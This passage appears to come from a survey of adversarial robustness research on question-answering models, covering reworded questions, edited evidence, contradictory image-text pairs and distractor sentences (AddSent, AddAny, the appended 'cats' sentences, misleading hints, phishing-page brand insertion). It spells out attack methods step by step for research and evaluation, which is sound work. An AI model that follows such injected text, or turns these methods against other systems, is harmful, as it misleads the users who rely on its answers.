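For RobuT, Zhao and colleagues had annotators rewrite questions while a small table question-answering model, TaBERT-small, answered each new version on screen. The annotators had to change the model's prediction without changing the table or the meaning of the question. They replaced key terms or changed the sentence structure, for instance by turning "When was the first game...?" into a request for the game's date.

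Some rewrites exploit a shortcut in the training data. In WikiTableQuestions, questions that require counting usually start with "how many", so a system can learn to count whenever it sees those words. Changing the phrase to "what is the quantity of" removes the cue, and systems trained on the dataset are then likely to answer wrongly. Neural Programmer's reliance on the word "many", which attribution analysis revealed in 2018, is probably an example of the same shortcut.

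Other rewrites remove the words that link a question to a column or cell. "Who had more points, Takaji Mori or Junji Kwano?" becomes "Who performed better...?", which drops the column name "points". It is debatable whether this is still the same question, since a player can perform better but score fewer points. A reader with the table would probably still infer that the points column is the one to use.

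The next table shows how the word-level rewrites affect five other models. WikiSQL, a second dataset, has simpler questions that mostly require finding cells and sometimes combining them.

| Model | WikiTableQuestions, before → after | Robustness accuracy | WikiSQL, before → after | Robustness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 45.6% → 38.6% | 77.8% | 82.7% → 58.9% | 68.0% |
| TableFormer | 49.5% → 42.7% | 78.5% | 82.1% → 57.0% | 66.7% |
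| TAPEX | 54.7% → 49.2% | 84.3% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 72.6% |
| OmniTab | 58.0% → 54.1% | 86.8% | 84.7% → 64.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3 | 41.2% → 40.3% | 93.7% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 92.2% |

The annotators never saw the answers of these five models, so the losses are evidence that the attacks transfer between models. TAPAS lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on WikiTableQuestions when annotators rewrote the questions to fool TaBERT. The losses on WikiSQL were far larger, perhaps because its simple questions depend more on matching words to column names. Sentence-level rewrites hurt TAPAS less, lowering its accuracy from 45.6% to 41.1% on WikiTableQuestions and from 79.3% to 66.7% on WikiSQL.

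It is harder to tell how much of the damage is transfer in the strict sense. A set of ordinary rewordings, written without a system to test them against, would show how many answers change under any rewording. The pattern across models suggests that shared training matters. Zhao and colleagues had trained the first four on the same questions, which contained the same shortcuts, while GPT-3 was given only two worked examples. But GPT-3 is also far larger, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

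GPT-3's figures come from 200 sampled questions for each test. Its 0.9-point drop on WikiTableQuestions is a net loss of about two questions, because it got roughly five wrong that it had previously answered correctly and three right that it had previously missed. The researchers also ran it at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs, so some of these changes might have occurred without any rewording. The result supports the claim that GPT-3 was robust to these rewrites, but doesn't show precisely how robust. GPT-3.5-turbo, a later model, had nearly the same robustness accuracy, 93.5%.

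### Adding related questions

In *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering*, Huang, Alfadly and colleagues (2019) added three related questions to a question about an image, without rewording the original. They turned every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used LASSO, a regression method that gives most candidates a weight of zero, to find the few in a large pool that best reproduce the main question in combination. They ranked the candidates by weight, with a higher weight meaning greater similarity to the main question. They expected less similar questions to act as stronger noise, and defined a robustness score from a model's accuracy with and without the added questions.

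Unlike a list of paraphrases, the method has an adjustable attack strength, but its stronger settings are hard to interpret. In the researchers' illustration, a person who thinks of "Mercedes Benz" keeps that answer when the added questions are similar, but may change it when they are not. If people also change their answers, a model that does so has not failed an adversarial test in Jia and Liang's sense.

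### Writing a new question altogether

In the best-known human-written test sets for images and passages, annotators did not have to reword existing questions. They could ask any valid question about the evidence that the system got wrong. For images, *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced AVQA, and *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdVQA. For passages, *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdversarialQA, a set of 36,000 questions. RobuT borrowed its procedure from *Beat the AI* but added the requirement to preserve meaning.

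| Test set | What stayed fixed | What annotators could change | Systems they tried to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobuT, question rewrites | Table and meaning of the question | Words or sentence structure | TaBERT-small |
| AVQA | Image | The whole question | LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER |
| AdVQA | Image | The whole question | MoViE+MCAN |
| AdversarialQA | Passage | The whole question and the choice of answer span | BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa |

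This freedom makes the attack easy. Annotators for AVQA had up to five tries per image and needed 1.6 on average. Other people confirmed that the system was wrong on 38.1% of all the questions asked. Li and colleagues compare this with Ribeiro's paraphrasing method, which succeeded on 11.6% of questions about 5,000 images and lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 63.0%. They use the gap to argue for human attackers, but it exists at least partly because a paraphrase must ask for the same answer, whereas an annotator can switch from the colour of a cat to the number of drawings on its tie. Li and colleagues also identify a real weakness in the automatic methods, which sometimes swap words that are similar in general but not in the picture, such as "window" and "skylights".

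AdVQA gives unusually clear evidence on how attacks transfer between models. Its annotators wrote questions to fool MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, which scored 73.6% on ordinary VQA questions but only 10.3% on theirs. Sheng and colleagues then retrained the same design from a different random starting point. The new copy scored 71.4% on ordinary questions and 26.6% on AdVQA. About 16 points of the original system's drop were therefore specific to that copy, while the rest also affected the retrained one.

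The questions were also hard for nearly every other system tested. BERT, a language model that saw only the question, scored 26.9%, and always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 27.4%. The best system, which could read text in pictures, scored 33.5%. People scored 91.2%, higher than their 80.8% on the ordinary questions, so vague questions can't explain the systems' failure. Rewording the question would not help a system that can't read the brand on a television. AVQA's questions were also hard for an older system that its annotators never attacked, which scored 19.7%, close to the smaller UNITER's 18.8%.

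For passages, annotators wrote a question, highlighted the answer and won if the system's answer had an F1 of 40% or less against theirs. They beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. RoBERTa scored 93.6 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions, so its score on the standard test was a poor guide to how easily people could defeat it. The rates count wins before other people checked the answers, and those people could not confirm the answer to about 17% of the questions written against RoBERTa.

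Rewording plays a part in AdversarialQA. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues also found more paraphrasing, comparison and reasoning over several sentences. However, they instructed annotators to avoid words from the passage, so the lower overlap does not show that the annotators themselves discovered the model's weakness to rewording.

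### Text added to mathematics problems

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* found that recent vision-language models still react to rewording in questions about colour. Three other recent studies use mathematics problems with no image, table or separate passage. In a word problem, the facts and the question form one text, so these results can't show whether a model has trouble with the question or with the evidence.

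*MSCR* (2025) comes closest to RobuT's word-level rewrites. It replaces one word in a problem. This change lowered accuracy for nearly all of the twelve language models tested and made their replies longer.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, 2025) instead looked for sentences that an attacker could append to any problem. They targeted reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Because these models are slow to query, the researchers attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o altered each problem for up to 20 rounds, and V3 failed on 574 of the 1,618 problems it originally solved. Of these altered problems, 114 also led to wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a transfer rate of 20%. But only 60% of the altered problems that the researchers checked by hand kept their meaning, and about 80% of those produced real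 errors, which leaves roughly 55 successes.

They took three general sentences from these attacks: a fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, a question about whether the answer could be around a certain number, and advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings. Only the fact about cats is plainly irrelevant. The advice on saving followed a problem about a shop that cost $25,000 to open, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and took ten months to recover its opening cost. The correct monthly revenue is $4,000. The model answered $4,625, which would be right if the owner set aside 20% of the profit, so it seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem.

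On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when a wrong answer with any of the three added sentences counted as a failure. Rajeev and colleagues describe this as a threefold increase, but much of it might come from counting three attempts. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single attempt and errors are random, three attempts with no added text would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences avoid this problem, and the most effective sentence doubled R1's error rate, from about three problems in 225 to about seven. If the paper numbers the sentences consistently, the fact about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The additions also more than doubled the length of replies in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1.

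In *Seirênes* (2026), a small model trained to mislead another writes a hint for each mathematics problem. The hint typically starts with a correct step and then adds a false one, such as treating two equal areas as proof that a whole figure is symmetrical. These hints also work on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A model that follows such a hint accepts a false claim about the problem, which is a different mistake from changing an answer because "What is" became "What's".

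## Changing the evidence so that the right answer changes

Unlike rewording the question, editing the evidence so that a different answer becomes right should change a model's answer. A model that repeats its old answer after such an edit is overstable, and was probably relying on learned patterns or memorized facts rather than the evidence.

In the medal example, swapping the gold counts of Norland and Estmark gives Norland 7 and Estmark 9. In the table, this exchanges two cells. In the passage, "nine gold medals" becomes "seven gold medals" for Norland, and "seven gold" becomes "nine gold" for Estmark. In the photograph, somebody repaints two digits on the scoreboard clearly enough for anyone to read. In all three, the answer to "Which nation won the most gold medals?" is now Estmark.

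A right answer after the swap isn't enough by itself. A model that ignores the word "gold" and adds up all the medals would also answer Estmark, which now has 22 medals to Norland's 17. Only the two versions together separate reading from shortcuts:

| What the model does | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the gold counts | Norland ✓ | Estmark ✓ |
| Names the first nation listed | Norland ✓ | Norland ✗ |
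| Adds up all the medals | Estmark ✗ | Estmark ✓ |

These nations are invented, so no model can have memorised who won. With a real medal table, a model that had memorised the result would repeat it after the swap, and its answers would match those of a model that always names the first nation.

### Language priors and VQA-CP

Early VQA systems often answered "2" to any question that began with "how many" and "white" to any question about colour. This tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording is called a language prior. To weaken such priors, VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. But the common answers were the same in the training and test data, so guessing them still earned points.

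Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that reward. They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their answer. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. They assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training. In the first version of the dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The pictures are unedited, so VQA-CP applies the test to a whole dataset rather than to one image, and every system must be retrained before being tested.

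| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only, no image | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN, a widely used image system | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The question-only system and SAN, which also uses the image, both lost 27.1 points between VQA v2 and VQA-CP. SAN scored about nine points higher than the question-only system on both datasets, so its entire loss could come from question-based guesses that were no longer right. MCB scored about 17 points higher than the question-only system on VQA v2 and about 20 points higher on VQA-CP.

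On the yes/no questions in VQA-CP, SAN scored 38.4% and MCB 41.0%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Their training had biased them towards the wrong answer. VQA-CP is a harsh test because the answers that are common for a type of question in training are almost never correct in the test set. In ordinary use, the common answer would often be right. Still, a person who has seen many white dogs does not call a black dog white when looking at it.

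### Familiar things with one part changed

Vision-language models are trained on far more than one dataset of questions, so researchers can't easily rearrange the training data and instead edit pictures of well-known things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited images to give animals an extra leg, add a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and remove single pieces from chessboards, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the altered images and a set of optical illusions, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar but wrong one.

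The models' scores varied widely by task. They scored 50.9% on the illusions, about what guessing would give, since there are only two possible answers and half of the illusions appear in their original form. The average over the other six tasks is 11.4%, and the score for animal legs was 2.1%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too.

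Counting is difficult for these models even when nothing is unusual, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from memory. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) addressed this with 554 pairs of images that mostly involve small numbers, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models with four answer options per question. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. The familiar number made up 39.1% of answers to the altered images, and other wrong numbers made up 11.4%. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors would be spread more evenly across the wrong options.

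Newer commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below two open models. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average, so its absence explains little of the gap, at least for those models. People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each figure comes from majority votes among 25 people, which cancel out individual mistakes, and the models' answers were not pooled in this way.

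Missing parts misled the models more often than extra parts. The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when an animal was missing a leg, and 22–36% of the time when something had an extra part.

The information needed for a right answer seems to reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features that vision encoders produce, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues increased the weight that 14 open models gave to the parts of the image containing what was to be counted, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This gain is small, especially since they chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so overlooking the right part of the image can't be the whole explanation.

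### The question or the image?

Results on VQA-CP suggest that image systems rely on the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues concluded that their image system relied largely on the image, because it kept much of its accuracy when the question was empty. The two findings are compatible. On the first VQA dataset, a question-only system tested by Agrawal and colleagues scored 48.2%, while Mudrakarta and colleagues' system scored about 27% with only the image and 61.1% with both inputs. The single-input scores add up to more than 61.1% because some answers, such as a common "yes", are easy to guess from either input. The comparison also favours the question, because the question-only system was trained to answer from questions alone, while Mudrakarta and colleagues' system was never trained on empty questions.

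The altered images suggest that the picture itself also triggers the habit. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, for instance "parrot" with "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. Recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to bring up the usual number. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, it rose more, from 17.05% to 38.14%. Words can strengthen the habit, since writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

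A model that relies on the image may therefore be recognising a chicken and answering "two", or it may be counting the legs. Both methods would fail with a blank image, so a test that removes the image can't distinguish them, but one that adds a third leg can.

### A photograph and a text that disagree

A model may also receive two pieces of evidence that contradict each other. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) distinguishes these conflicts from conflicts between a source and the model's memory. In the medal example, the scoreboard might show Norland ahead while an accompanying report lists Estmark first.

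Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, built thousands of these cases. GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description for each of several sets of image questions, and ten models then answered with the image and one description in front of them. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors, and the image always determined the right answer. To measure which source a model followed, the researchers also asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone. Among the questions where those two answers differed, let $p_{\text{txt}}$ be the share where the combined answer matched the text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share where it matched the image-only answer. Then

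$$\text{Text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

If a model gives the text's answer 60 times in 100, the image's answer 20 times and some other answer 20 times, its ratio is 60/80, or 75%. The table shows accuracy with the image alone and with a false description added.

| Model | Photographs | Text preference, photographs | Scanned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
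| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 9.6% | 87.0% → 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 27.1% | 85.0% → 73.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 29.2% | 90.5% → 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% → 42.9% | 67.6% | 64.0% → 15.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 28.7% | 85.5% | 53.6% → 10.0% |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase suits the LLaVA models but not Claude Sonnet, which lost almost nothing. It also fits Qwen2-VL poorly, because that model followed the text about as rarely as GPT-4o did. Qwen2-VL still lost 35 points on photographs, so the contradictory text probably led it to a fair number of answers that matched neither source.

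Phi-3.5, another open model, followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on the image rather than the text reduced its average preference for text only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

One of their checks also gives a newer figure for language priors. With no image and only an unrelated Wikipedia passage, the open model Molmo-7B-D answered 35.4% of the questions about photographs correctly, and GPT-4o answered 18.7% correctly. GPT-4o's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it has a weaker prior, because a model can also reply that it doesn't know.

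### Passages, with and without the question

For passages, the simplest check is to remove the information in either the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* by training reading systems on altered data. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only version, they filled the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

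| Dataset | Both inputs | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news stories | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What, news stories | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

In every dataset except SQuAD, the system fills in a missing word. For missing verbs, the question alone gave a better result than the question with its passage. Of the two news datasets, CNN replaces people's names with placeholders, while Who-did-What keeps them. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that systems memorised facts about particular people and used them to guess.

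SQuAD's question-only score of 4.0 is a very good result for the dataset but a poor guide to current models. The 2018 system could only copy words from its passage, which was gibberish with answers to other questions mixed in. A current language model can answer without a passage. If asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, it may well produce "Prague" from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read anything.

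*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) uses substitution to test whether an answer comes from the passage or from the model's memory. For the Tesla question, an attacker would replace "Prague" with "Lisbon" throughout the passage. The answer "Lisbon" would then come from the passage, and "Prague" from memory. The test only works on questions the model can answer from memory, so the researcher should first ask each one without a passage. The new name should also be of the same kind as the old one, because a model would have good reason to ignore a passage that said Tesla moved to something other than a place.

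The text-only runs in *Words or Vision* give indirect evidence about newer models. When the models were given a false description and no image, GPT-4o's answers matched the truth only 17.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet's 16.2%. The models had little basis for rejecting the text, since it described a photograph they weren't shown and probably hadn't memorized. We therefore can't use these results to predict how they would respond to a passage edited to place Tesla in Lisbon.

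### Changing the values in a table

A table system that writes a database query has an advantage here because the database computes the answer from whatever the cells now contain. If the query sorts by the gold column, the swap changes its result from Norland to Estmark. But a program that takes the top row, as Neural Programmer's did for a medal table, would still return Norland.

*FREB-TQA* (2024), a benchmark built from four table datasets, tests for shortcuts by removing the cells that a question depends on. If somebody blanks the gold column and the system still answers "Norland", the answer can't have come from the gold counts. The benchmark leaves out questions about table layout, which make up about 10% of WikiTableQuestions. TAPAS made the most use of cell values, but every system tested also took shortcuts based on the question. According to Zhou and colleagues, systems that work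 through a table in separate steps handled changed values best. These results don't measure how often any system repeats a memorised answer.

Memorisation is a growing concern for tables too. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models may already have seen WikiTableQuestions during training, which would inflate their scores. Editing the cells of a well-known table so that the right answer changes would help expose this, since a model that has memorised the answers would keep giving the old ones.

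The likely source of a wrong answer depends on the type of evidence. In older image systems it was mostly the wording of the question, and in newer ones it is often a familiar object. For passages it may be a memorised fact, and for tables the order of the rows or a cue in the question. A single edit isn't always enough to identify the source, but a second one can help. Replacing all the names with invented ones rules out memorised facts, and shuffling the rows rules out a dependence on their order.

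### When trusting memory is reasonable

A model is sometimes right to trust its memory over the evidence. Documents contain errors, and *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* cites work showing that real Wikipedia passages can support incompatible answers. *CC-VQA* (2026) points out that when a system searches a collection of articles to help answer a question about an image, the retrieved text may be inaccurate and mislead a model whose own knowledge was right. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for overruling a damaged table where a reader would notice and correct the error.

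The same argument applies to pictures. Suppose a model counts legs correctly 95% of the time, about as well as Vo and colleagues' classifier, and that its mistakes on four-legged dogs always give five. Suppose also that one dog picture in 1,000 really shows five legs. When the model counts five, the chance that five is right is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95 + 0.999\times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

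The model would do much better to answer "four". But if it learns that one picture in ten has been altered to show five legs, the same calculation gives a 68% chance that its count of five is right, so it should trust that count. Alzahrani and colleagues tried roughly this by telling models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Sensible distrust of strange pictures can explain only part of the failure, because a model with that distrust should have improved more after the warning.

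Deng and colleagues found that models weighed sources somewhat reasonably. They tended to follow the image when they were confident about it and unsure about the text, and to follow the text in the opposite case. But confidence is a weak safeguard when an attacker controls one of the sources. In another of their tests, models had to identify the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site can insert a misleading brand name into that code. With false names inserted, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed near 89%, while Molmo-7B-D's fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

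## Distracting sentences added to passages

An attacker can also add a distractor to a passage, which is a sentence that looks relevant to the question but doesn't change the answer. Jia and Liang added one to the end of SQuAD passages. At the start, it would have taken the place of the topic sentence, and in the middle, it might have separated a word like "he" from the person it refers to.

### Building a sentence with AddSent

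AddSent makes the distractor out of the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for others that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one false answer for each. In this case it is "Central Park".
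3. About 50 hand-written rules join the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent uses whichever surviving version does the model most damage. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

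The first step, changing words in the question, keeps the test fair because a statement about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which an added sentence had fooled one of the systems and found only one conflict, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". If the program finds no word to change, or the crowd workers reject every version, the passage stays as it was, so the scores slightly understate the effect of the sentences that are added.

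### Searching for words with AddAny

AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common English words and goes through the ten positions in random order. In each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's performance most. It repeats this for up to six rounds and stops as soon as the model's answer shares no word with the right one. If the attack hasn't succeeded after three rounds, it adds four more random starting sequences and searches from all five. For a ten-word question, each round takes about 300 queries per sequence, so a full search takes more than 5,000.

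The search also needs the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9 and a completely wrong answer 0.1, so its expected F1 is 0.9. If a new word lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.7, the expected F1 also falls to 0.7. The model still answers "Prague", but the search can keep that word and build on it. An attacker who saw only the model's answers couldn't tell that the word had helped.

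The result is gibberish with many of the question's words in it. Another variant, AddCommon, runs the same search with common words only.

### Results in 2017

Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on two designs, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. They tested each design as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several models. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
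|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

AddSent lowered the average of the four scores from 75.7 to 31.3, and AddAny lowered it to 6.7. Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve systems that they hadn't used while developing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

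With one randomly chosen sentence added, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems fell to an average of 46.6. The systems' average drop was about three-quarters of their drop under AddSent, which could choose from up to five sentences, so the number of attempts explains only a small part of their losses.

Systems that scored higher on ordinary SQuAD passages were little better at withstanding the added sentences. A simple logistic regression system from 2016 fell from 50.4 to 23.2, keeping 46% of its score. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest of the sixteen systems on unaltered passages, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, keeping 49%. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader kept more, at 58–59%. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader's ability to relate distant parts of a passage helped it find all the evidence for the right answer.

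### Why the added sentence works

When AddSent made one of the four main systems fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% when it made people fail.

This is overstability, because the system treats a statement about NBC as the answer to a question about ABC. Matching words would produce this mistake, since the statement contains "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" and gives a name where the question calls for one. In another example, the question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from John Elway, who was named in the passage, to Jeff Dean when the added sentence said that Dean wore the number 37 jersey in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

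The results support this explanation. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared an exact run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. If the passage repeats a phrase from the question, the genuine sentence matches the question better than a distractor in which some of those words have changed.

The ensemble also withstood the attack more often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question that may remove most of the resemblance, since fewer matching words remain than in a long one. Mudrakarta and colleagues found similar evidence using attribution, as distractors succeeded more often when they kept the question's high-scoring words.

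### Meaningful and meaningless text on other models

Jia and Liang also took the text they had built against one system and tested it on the other three. The next table shows the results for text built against the single Match-LSTM model.

| Text built against single Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
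| AddAny | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |

AddAny was much more effective against the model it targeted than against other models. The single BiDAF model lost 71 points when AddAny attacked it directly, but 18 points, about a quarter as much, when the text was generated to attack another model. AddSent transferred better, since text generated for another model lowered BiDAF's score by 35 points, 85% of the drop from a direct attack.

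A meaningful distractor seems to exploit the systems' shared tendency to look for a sentence with the question's words and a suitable answer. Most of this damage doesn't depend on the target, because AddOneSent lowers the single BiDAF model's score by 30 points without querying any system. AddAny's gibberish seems to exploit details of one trained model, since even the Match-LSTM ensemble still scored 54.1. The label of overstability also fits AddAny less well, because a meaningless string of words has no different meaning for the model to overlook.

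But the two attacks differ in how much they search, as well as in whether the added text makes sense. AddSent chooses among at most five sentences, while AddAny may query one model thousands of times, which could by itself fit the added text to that model's quirks. An equally long search restricted to grammatical sentences would show how much of the difference comes from meaning.

### Stronger reading systems

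Pre-trained language models reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted AddSent to RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages. They altered each question, combined it with a wrong option to form a sentence, and inserted that sentence at a random point in the passage. They then repeated this with another wrong option. For a question about what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, one added sentence described Zimmerman trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison from something else.

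| Model | Original | With two added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5% | 25.5% |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 54.1% |
| RoBERTa | 83.7% | 62.3% |
| ALBERT | 86.0% | 69.2% |

BERT did no better than guessing among the four options, while ALBERT kept 80% of its accuracy. People answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 altered questions correctly, and Si and colleagues attribute the human mistakes to misreadings unrelated to the added text. ALBERT still seems to have relied on matching words, because its accuracy fell further, to 52.0%, when the researchers left the passage unchanged and replaced the wrong options with phrases copied from it.

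Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA, a small pre-trained model, on the original AddSent sentences. Before any training on such sentences, the base version answered 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions with an exact match and 68.9% of the AddSent questions. A version about one-eighth the size fell from 78.2% to 54.0%. The researchers seem to have scored over 3,000 items individually instead of taking the worst result for each question, so AddOneSent is the closer comparison from 2017. Neither this study nor the one by Si and colleagues tested a large language model.

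### Edits made by Wikipedia editors

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested large language models on SQuAD passages with changes that nobody had designed as attacks. They replaced each passage with a later version of the same paragraph from Wikipedia's edit history, and kept the new version only if it still contained the text of the right answer. Sixteen BERT-type models each lost at most about 1.5% of their F1.

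The researchers then collected questions on which edits had made such models fail and tested newer models on them. On 234 questions from the first version of SQuAD, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87.6% to 73.9%. The researchers had not used either model to choose the questions, so some failures seem to transfer between models.

However, the net losses were small, at 17 questions for GPT-4o and 32 for Llama. People who checked a separate sample of 210 failures judged that 86% of the edited passages still allowed a reader to find the answer. If the same rate held for the 234 questions, about 33 would no longer be answerable from their passages, enough to account for either loss.

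Natural edits also seem to work differently from AddSent, which leaves every original sentence in place. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of answerable cases where no model failed, but in only 34.5% of those where an edit caused at least one model to fail. Many of the failures apparently came from changes to that sentence.

Losses were larger on harder datasets. Thirteen language models lost an average of 22% of their accuracy on DROP, whose questions require reasoning such as arithmetic over a passage. Some of this loss may be due to edits that changed the correct answers. For example, if a question asks for the difference between two numbers and an editor corrects one of them, the correct answer changes even if the old answer still appears in the text.

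### Distracting passages from a search

Many systems now search a collection of documents and give the model several passages to answer from. Some will be on topic but useless, so distractors reach the model even without an attacker.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures how misleading such a passage is. The researchers give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that it answers anyway:

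$$\text{Distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{model declines}\mid \text{question, passage})$$

The experiment added one distracting passage to a prompt that already contained the right passage. Distractors were classed as hard if they scored above 0.8 and weak if they scored below 0.2. A hard distractor lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 82.6% to 71.5%, and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 81.1% to 75.2%. A weak one lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and 1.0 point, respectively. Across seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. Models had already given answers based on these passages when reading them alone, so an ordinary search result would do less harm on average.

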